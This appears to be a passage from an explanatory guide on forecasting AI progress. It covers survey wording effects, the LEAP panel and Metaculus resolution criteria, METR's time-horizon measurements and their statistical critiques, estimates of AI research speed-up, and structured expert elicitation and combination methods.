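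Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute, sees the result as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, distinct from the broader effect of question wording. Another of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably distorted the tournament forecasts less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a far smaller distortion would still matter. If the format inflated the experts' 6 percent by a factor of only 100, the undistorted answer would be 0.06 percent. Anyone using such a number as an input should record the response format beside it.

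### Predicted shares reported as probabilities

Forecasts of a scenario are harder to settle than forecasts of a date because a scenario describes a whole state of the world. The institute had this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which since June 2025 has collected regular forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. An early question used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, much like those in the survey of economists, and AI could easily match one scenario in some respects and another in the rest. Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, whereas Bouchard read it as describing something close to AGI.

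The institute let the panel settle the question. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". Researchers call this intersubjective resolution, because a group's future judgement replaces an observable fact. It lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question it could not otherwise score. On average, the experts predicted that 23 percent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent the slow one. When the institute announced the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

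In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard objected that these figures were not probabilities. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election might be 70 or 90 percent, depending on how uncertain the prediction is.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Ana, Ben and Chloe are asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", and all of them answer 30 percent. Their reasons are different:

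| Forecaster | Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| Ben | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Chloe | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |

Ana's expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15 = 30. Only Ben's answer equals his probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Chloe is certain that progress will not be rapid, but she expects 30 percent of the panel to call it rapid. A reader who sees only the three answers cannot work out the beliefs in the second column.

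Ana's best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the squared error, as the panel did, her best answer is 30, the probability-weighted average of the shares she considers possible. If they penalise the absolute error, it is 15, the share she thinks has an 80 percent chance of occurring. Neither answer matches the 20 percent probability she gives to rapid progress.

An expected share equals the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will say "rapid". Forecasting expert opinion is reasonable, but few readers of the announcement would have understood that this was the forecast.

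Murphy replied within days and agreed that the report should say "best matching", since a world that resembles the rapid scenario more than the other two may not contain everything in that scenario. At first he defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's collective judgement could stand in for the truth. He also pointed out that this question was deliberately brief and most of the survey consisted of ordinary questions with observable answers. Another forum user, titotal, took up the argument about shares and persuaded the institute. By 2 December the report stated that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

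The correction made the description accurate, but it did not show how respondents had understood the question. At least one, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, since the institute's own staff had described it wrongly in the report. titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel's verdict that the institute could score. This would make a long survey slightly longer, but it would produce the number most readers wanted. The institute maintained that its main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. The error matters most to anyone who used the report's 23 percent as an input elsewhere.

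### Criteria that can be settled and criteria that matter

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that anyone can join, tries to solve the problem with detailed rules. In January 2020 a user named Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its criteria require a single system to do several things. It has to match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It has to explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. It also has to pass the kind of Turing test required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people in conversation.

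These rules remove most of the argument about what "weakly general" means by replacing the term with something narrower. A company with an AI system that runs half its business has no commercial reason to make it play Montezuma's Revenge. Such a system could change the economy without resolving the question, while a much less useful system built for the purpose could resolve it. The limit of ten SAT exams passes the clairvoyant test, but outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data to check it.

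The reference to the Loebner Prize did not work well either. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted only five forecasters, whose median forecast was July 2031. The platform closed the question in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". A criterion based on an outside source, such as a prize or a survey, depends on that source continuing in the same form, which is why the agency's question needed a rule for a missing business survey.

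The platform's companion question, about the first general AI system, has criteria closer to what people mean by the term. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces them, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants exchange text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. It must also have general robotic abilities. But the administrators of Metaculus decide whether a test was well enough designed, so a forecaster has to predict their judgement as well as the technology, much as the LEAP panellists had to predict one another's.

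The community's median dates for the two questions have moved as follows:

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder (2023), a technology news site. January 2026 has passed, and both questions were still open in mid-2026. At that time, Metaculus listed about 1,800 forecasters for weakly general AI and about 1,900 for general AI. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

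Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the median for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier. The median for weakly general AI went as late as June 2028 on Metaculus during that period, but moved by only about six weeks overall. If both questions measured progress towards the same thing, good news about AI should bring both dates forward. One possible explanation is that the date for weakly general AI now depends largely on when somebody runs the required tests and whether Metaculus accepts the results. The forecasts alone aren't enough to confirm this, because people may also have changed their minds about the Turing test or the video game.

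The definitions matter for other forecasts too. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in mid-2026 the median was 28. If the demonstration with Montezuma's Revenge comes two years after systems could first have managed it, the measured gap will be two years shorter, even though the technology developed no faster. An analyst who used the 28 months to estimate how quickly AI improves would unknowingly build that delay into the estimate.

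Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments work best when results arrive soon and leave no room for dispute, but that on the largest risks feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A partial remedy is to ask several narrow questions and keep the broad concept alongside them. Sarma and colleagues report that people who write detailed AI scenarios make a similar case for intermediate milestones, because critics then have to say which step they find implausible.

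For the agency, this could mean asking how many companies use AI for month-long projects, whether an independent evaluator has measured a 160-hour horizon, and how many serious accidents companies have reported. None of these is the same as "AI that does a month of skilled work without help". If companies report many such projects while the evaluator still measures a horizon of 40 hours, the analysts will know that at least one of their criteria does not match the concept, and they can look for the reason before the agency hires anyone.

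## Measuring the inputs

Once the agency has written its question, it needs values for the present time horizon H0 and the doubling time D. Both have to come from other people's measurements, which can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. Before using a published measurement, a forecaster should ask what the measurers observed, on which sample, through which statistical model, and how far the published number is from the quantity the forecast needs. The last question concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after. For example, a company can measure its employees' typing speed accurately, on a large sample, and still learn little about how well they write.

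### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a research non-profit. Its test suite has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Most of the tasks are software engineering jobs, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

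METR times software engineers, typically about four per task, as they attempt each task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. When too few people succeeded or nobody tried, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated times at 29 percent.

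Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records whether each attempt passed. A 10-hour horizon means that the system is expected to pass half of its attempts at tasks that take people 10 hours. It does not mean that the system can work for 10 hours, because METR ignores how long the attempts take.

Few tasks take exactly 10 hours, so METR fits a curve to the results on tasks of all lengths. In its model, the chance of success depends on the task's human time t:

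chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

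Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any probability:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4. With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a system with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 2.5 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it would be a sixteenth, or less than 40 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50 percent horizon in March 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent and about 70 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a slope near 0.6. A model described as able to do "12-hour tasks" would therefore still have failed about one time in five on tasks of little more than an hour.

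### What the modelling choices change

In March 2026, after finding a mistake in its fitting method, METR published a note on how much these horizons depend on its own choices. The method had penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to avoid fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve through its results reaches 50 percent at a longer task. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50 percent horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 percent. The penalty had tended to shorten the horizons of weak systems, so it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

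METR then estimated what other reasonable changes would do to the horizons of recent systems:

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Using other curve shapes | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | within 5–10% for most systems, down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | down for most recent systems |
| Correcting for noise in human times | down by perhaps 30% (anything from 0 to 60% is possible) | up by perhaps 20% (0 to 50%) |
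| Capping human times at 8 hours | down by 10–15% | smaller change |

The shape of the curve matters because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while real systems occasionally fail them. These failures strongly affect the fit and make the curve shallower. To show the effect, METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, its 50 percent horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Judged by the headline 50 percent horizon alone, the system would appear to have got worse.

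METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves that never predict more than 99.5 percent success and simple rolling averages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and 2 at 80 percent. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all systems predicted best, which suggests that eight attempts at each of 228 tasks are too few to estimate each system's slope well.

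About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, so an AI system might have met them in training. Leaving them out cut the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On one of them, the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, had failed every attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the new system also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. If so, the difference of nearly five hours reflects which tasks were in the suite. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, already account for it.

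Those intervals do not allow for errors in the human times, which METR found to be large. About 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because those are disproportionately tasks whose listed times are too long. A system that passes a "20-hour" task may have passed one that usually takes 12 hours. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, since extrapolating to less noise than the data contain is mostly guesswork.

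Nearly all these alternatives stay inside the published intervals, which is reassuring about any single horizon but less so about the doubling time. METR's noise correction made little difference to 50 percent horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so the error mostly affects the newest systems, and this distorts the trend. Suppose that two measurements ten months apart gave horizons of 2.5 and 10 hours. That is two doublings, so D is 5 months. If the second horizon should have been 7 hours, there were only about 1.5 doublings, and D is 6.7 months. The agency's target would then be about 30 months away instead of 20, because the correction both lowers H0 and raises D.

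The agency's 160-hour target is also more than five times longer than any task METR has used, and the newest systems are already near the upper end of the suite's range, where the data constrain the curve least. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A forecaster who wants H0 for December 2026 therefore has to extend the trend to that date before forecasting, and should label the result as an estimate.

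### Whether every doubling is an equal step

The extrapolation formula counts doublings, and it treats the step from 4 minutes to 8 as equivalent to the step from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by reanalysing METR's results for all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. They let the data determine the line's shape:

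log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2 t)

Here α is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's model with a shared slope. The fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, partly shared with other tasks in its family. It is an item-response theory model, the kind exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers.

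The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. A system therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger gain for the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So a constant doubling time across the whole chart would not mean that ability had grown at a constant pace.

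To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise in the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, rotating through all five. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The new models did better on all 12 than a logistic curve with one shared slope, which had beaten METR's original model on 11. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves are nearly the same.

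The correction therefore changes the estimates for earlier AI systems more than those for current ones. Estimating D from every system since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, includes the easy stretch. Using only systems with horizons above 30 minutes avoids it but leaves fewer data points. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The model is fitted without release dates, so it could not have produced the trend by itself.

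They also found that repeated attempts carry less information than their number suggests. When one system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours is therefore more like one that reliably does some 10-hour tasks and reliably fails others than one that has an even chance on each. A company that reran the failures would gain less than it might expect.

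In judging construct validity, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number each is enough for ability and difficulty, and that human time is well measured and means the same thing across tasks. They test whether human time predicts AI success and whether the relationship is the same along the whole scale. Human time predicts AI success well over the whole suite, and poorly only in the stretch of the scale where the relationship is flat.

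Human time may not predict AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where human time had little correlation with AI success. They also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of labour-market tasks. The agency's question covers any skilled project of 160 hours, including accounting and design, so a horizon measured on software is at best a stand-in for H0. The suite also consists of tasks that a program can score, so it is hard to include projects whose aims change halfway through or whose quality only a client can judge.

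Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability α. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit), more closely than METR's horizons matched the new horizons. They conclude that METR may have been measuring software ability, even though it reported the results as time. Either number can show whether AI systems are improving, but the agency's target is in hours, and converting ability into hours requires f. No data exist on f beyond 30 hours. If f has another flat stretch between 40 and 160 hours, the agency will have far less time than the formula predicts, and if f becomes steeper there, it will have more.

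### How much AI speeds up research

Many forecasts, including Davidson's simulation, contain a variable for how much AI speeds up AI research. This variable should equal the pace of progress with AI divided by the pace the same researchers would have achieved with the same computers but without AI. Nobody can observe the second pace, so researchers measure other things instead.

The cheapest method is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. Their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

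METR expected this difference, because people who have AI choose different tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and the other 20 using AI to build data displays that would have taken her 100 hours without it. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is 3 times as fast. But without AI she would not have built most of the displays. If they are worth only 40 hours of her ordinary work to the project, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours to 60, or 1.5 times. METR considers the change in value closer to what a forecast of research progress needs, though people find it harder to estimate than the change in speed.

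The survey answers are weak evidence about either quantity. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR recruited many other respondents through its staff's networks. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR's own employees, who know the earlier research on overestimation, reported smaller gains than any other group. Of seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures, METR could inspect the finished work of two and is confident that both exaggerated.

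Researchers can time people's work instead of relying on their impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. The survey respondents of 2026 remembered a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial was under way. They were different people doing different work, but the trial is a good reason to doubt their memory.

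The 19 percent figure was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and provides little evidence about current ones. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include a possible slowdown. Taking 18 percent less time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, far from the 3 times that people reported in the survey.

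METR calls these results unreliable because AI had become too popular among developers for the method to work. Some would not take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. The missing people and tasks were probably those that gain most from AI, so METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on the speed-up.

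*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, 25 percent for the developer who gained most, and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The last estimate supports METR's view that gains are larger where people expect them, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

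Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, which is easier to count than the resulting speedup. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). People who write only a quarter of the code are not necessarily working four times as fast. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its main findings.

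AI's share of the coding at Google DeepMind can accurately be given as over 75 percent or about 12 percent, depending on the measure. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, AI wrote over 75 percent of the company's production code, but staff handed 11.9 percent of code changes over completely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. People still had to edit the other 88 percent or so. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

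Google DeepMind's evidence for "no significant acceleration" is not conclusive. Its index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 30 percent faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but roughly half a year of data may be too little to detect a change of that size. The index reflects money and computing power as well as AI assistance, so even a significant rise would not have shown how much of it was due to AI. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to money and computing power. It also consulted 12 of its senior managers and specialists, but their impressions may be no more accurate than those of other technical workers.

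Six weeks later, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the recent gains partly to AI systems that help develop their successors. He gave no figure for the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) pointed out, so a modeller cannot use the statement as an input. The share of code is also becoming less useful as a measure, because once it is near 100 percent it can barely rise however much the systems improve. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the 75 percent figure "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code the company touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

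An example with invented numbers shows how one AI system can produce all these different measurements. Dubach puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of software development. Suppose that it takes 30 percent of a research team's time, that AI writes 75 percent of the code, and that this halves the time spent on coding. A project that used to take 100 days of work now takes 85. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not provide. If the number of chips stays the same and progress grows with the square root of the work the team does, the results are:

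| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 75% |
| Speed-up on coding | 2 times |
| Speed-up on all the team's work | 1.18 times |
| Speed-up of progress | 1.08 times |

Even if coding took no time at all, the team would work only 1.43 times as fast, because 70 percent of its work would remain. A modeller who entered 2 as the research speed-up would overstate the gain in progress about twelvefold, as 100 percent instead of 8 percent, even though the measurement itself was correct. Recording the input as "time per coding task, randomised trial, open-source developers, late 2025" instead of "AI speed-up" makes that mistake harder to make, because the missing conversions are visible. The share of time spent on coding could come from a time-use study. The square root is much harder to measure, and a modeller will probably have to ask people who run such research. For the speed-up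 itself, METR similarly suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become.

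## Obtaining input values from experts

The agency will also have to ask people for one of its inputs. METR's measurements give the doubling time of past systems, but the agency needs one for the next two years. Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining such numbers from experts.

Structured expert elicitation takes weeks of skilled people's time, so an analyst should first ask whether it is worth doing. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for people who decide which medical treatments to fund, see little need for it when existing data already settle the value. They also doubt its benefit when experts know too little to narrow the range. It makes sense when understanding the uncertainty better could change the decision. The doubling time meets this condition because the agency's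 choice changes at 4.5 months.

Suppose an official skips the procedure and emails three acquaintances to ask how fast AI is improving, mentioning that the last doubling time she saw was seven months. Their answers will probably cluster around seven, because people adjust too little from a number they have just seen, an error psychologists call anchoring. Their ranges will probably be too narrow. Someone who has just watched an impressive demonstration, or who owns shares in an AI company, may overrate the pace. The acquaintances may also be estimating different quantities, if one is thinking of systems on sale and another of systems still inside laboratories.

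Professional question writers have this last problem too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

### An elicitation step by step

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one procedure in enough detail for others to follow. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and a single group then needs two to six weeks to answer up to about 30 questions.

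The agency would start by recruiting 10 to 20 people. Groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members, and age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of who will estimate well. Hemming and colleagues therefore look for people with different backgrounds who understand the questions. For the doubling time, the group might include someone who builds AI agents, someone who tests them, a manager of long software projects and a known sceptic.

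Before the experts are briefed, at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, review the draft questions. If a draft asked "How quickly will the time horizon double?", they would ask which evaluator and success rate it refers to and whether unreleased systems count. At the briefing, the organisers explain the purpose, go through the questions, and ask the experts not to discuss them with one another yet.

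Each expert then privately gives four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two bounds. Giving the extremes first makes people consider how each could come about before they settle on a favourite number. Suppose that an expert answers 3, 9 and 5 months and is 60 percent sure. To compare her with people who chose other confidence levels, the analyst stretches every range to a common level, here 80 percent:

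lower bound = 5 − (5 − 3) × 80/60 = 2.3 months

upper bound = 5 + (9 − 5) × 80/60 = 10.3 months

Stretching an expert's range to 80 percent confidence is crude, but the expert can correct the result in the next round. The organisers didn't ask everyone for an 80 percent range directly because experiments found that people were less overconfident when they stated their own level of confidence.

The experts next see a chart of everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the value high or low. They don't have to agree. After the discussion each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages those. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts first gave 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the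 discussion three people revised their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The median of the first answers would have been 0.5 or less, so the choice of average mattered as much as the discussion did.

Hemming and colleagues withhold background data from experts until after the first round to prevent anchoring, while Murphy and colleagues show it with the question to save time and clear up misunderstandings. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist, they showed respondents a baseline of 2 percent. A newer version of the source paper later gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. Nobody knows how far the lower baseline pulled down the median forecast, which was 18 percent for 2030.

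### Four protocols

The IDEA protocol is one of several protocols for obtaining values from experts. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and in how their answers are combined.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield framework | Private estimates, then a discussion with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
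| Delphi | Only anonymous summaries between rounds | Mean or median of the last round |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private rounds | Average of the second round |
| Cooke's classical model | None needed | Average weighted by results on test questions |

Delphi has the longest record. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted five studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings, one in which they were less accurate and one tie. Compared with simple averages of people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Many of these studies asked students questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and most organisers passed on only averages between rounds. In one of Rowe and Wright's own experiments, accuracy improved most when panellists saw one another's reasons. Those who saw reasons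 changed their answers less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth.

Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts judge present levels better than they predict change. A panel's estimate of H0 might therefore be more trustworthy than its estimate of D, though the agency has less need of a panel for H0.

The developers of IDEA tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies began in 2011, and found that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi made it more accurate. The questions were about geopolitics and were resolved during the tournament. IDEA suits an AI forecast when the experts live in different countries and the analysts want to keep disagreements visible.

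In the Sheffield framework, the facilitator asks the group to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Soares and colleagues recommend the framework where evidence is scarce and experts need to learn from one another, as with a new kind of AI system. They warn that the pressure to agree can make the final range too narrow. If half the agency's experts put the doubling time at 4 months and half at 6, a consensus on 5 would harm the agency by hiding their disagreement about when to hire.

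### Test questions

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology proposed that analysts should measure how good each expert is. They ask for a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for ten or so quantities whose true values the analysts know, or soon will, and the experts do not. If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below her lowest number, 45 percent between the lowest and the middle one, 45 percent between the middle and the highest, and 5 percent above. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula that measures how far the results stray from these shares:

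R = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share in each of the four intervals, s is the share that occurred, and the sum runs over the intervals. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would get an R at least this large by bad luck, which analysts read from the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

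| | Below 5th | 5th–50th | 50th–95th | Above 95th | R | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Dora | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

Emil was 90 percent sure of each of his ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them. The method also rewards narrow ranges, through an information score that roughly doubles when a range halves. If Dora's information score is 1 and Emil's is 2, their weights are 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and 0.014 × 2 = 0.028, so Dora's answers get 95 percent of the weight in the combined forecast. Analysts may give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off.

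Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts, of whom only 140 had accuracy scores above 0.05. The differences between experts are unlikely to be due to chance, because randomly shuffling answers among the members of a panel almost never produced such a spread. Cooke and colleagues then used about 80 percent of the test questions to set each expert's weight and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since their average accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. However, Cooke invented the weighting method, and many of the studies concern fields with long records, such as volcanoes and food safety.

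A useful test question requires the same skill as the real question and has an answer that exists or soon will, but that the experts have not looked up. Soares and colleagues describe a study of antibiotic resistance whose analysts met all three conditions by using past resistance rates to test people who were forecasting future ones. The agency could similarly ask experts to estimate the scores of new AI systems on a benchmark whose results are not yet public. Finding ten such questions every time would be harder, because people who follow AI closely tend to know the published results.

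Forecasters can't test experts on past cases of automated AI research, or of AI accidents that killed thousands, because there are none. An expert who estimated last month's scores precisely may still be wrong about whether the trend will break, and weighting by test performance would then give her mistaken forecast most of the influence. A forecaster without good test questions has little choice but to weight experts equally, which Rowe and Wright recommend for Delphi studies.

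### The combining rule

Equal weights do not settle how to average. Suppose that one expert gives an AI accident a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 50 percent. The mean is 25.5 percent. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is the square root of 1/99 × 1, or about 0.1. Odds of 0.1 correspond to a probability of 9.1 percent. With five experts, the median gives another answer again:

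| Rule | 1% and 50% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 25.5% | 13.6% |
| Median | 25.5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 9.1% | 6.1% |

An agency that can spend $20 million to avoid a loss of $100 million should prepare if the probability of the loss is above 20 percent. With the two experts in the table, the agency's decision depends on the rule for combining their estimates. That rule is therefore an assumption of the forecast, like the growth pattern.

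The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the two experts has the true probability but cannot tell which. Murphy and colleagues used the mean for their scenario question because the means of answers that add up to 100 percent also add up to 100 percent, whereas medians may not. Its drawback is that the largest estimate dominates. If the cautious expert said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the mean would still be about 25 percent.

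The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 9.1 to 1 percent, because it gives a lot of weight to the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One advantage is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of the mean of their probabilities. But a single answer of zero forces the result to zero, and people state very small probabilities least reliably, as the public's answers to the extinction question in two formats showed. Anyone using the geometric mean for such risks should check how much the result depends on the smallest answers. The median is less affected by very high or very low answers, but it ignores a well-informed outlier.

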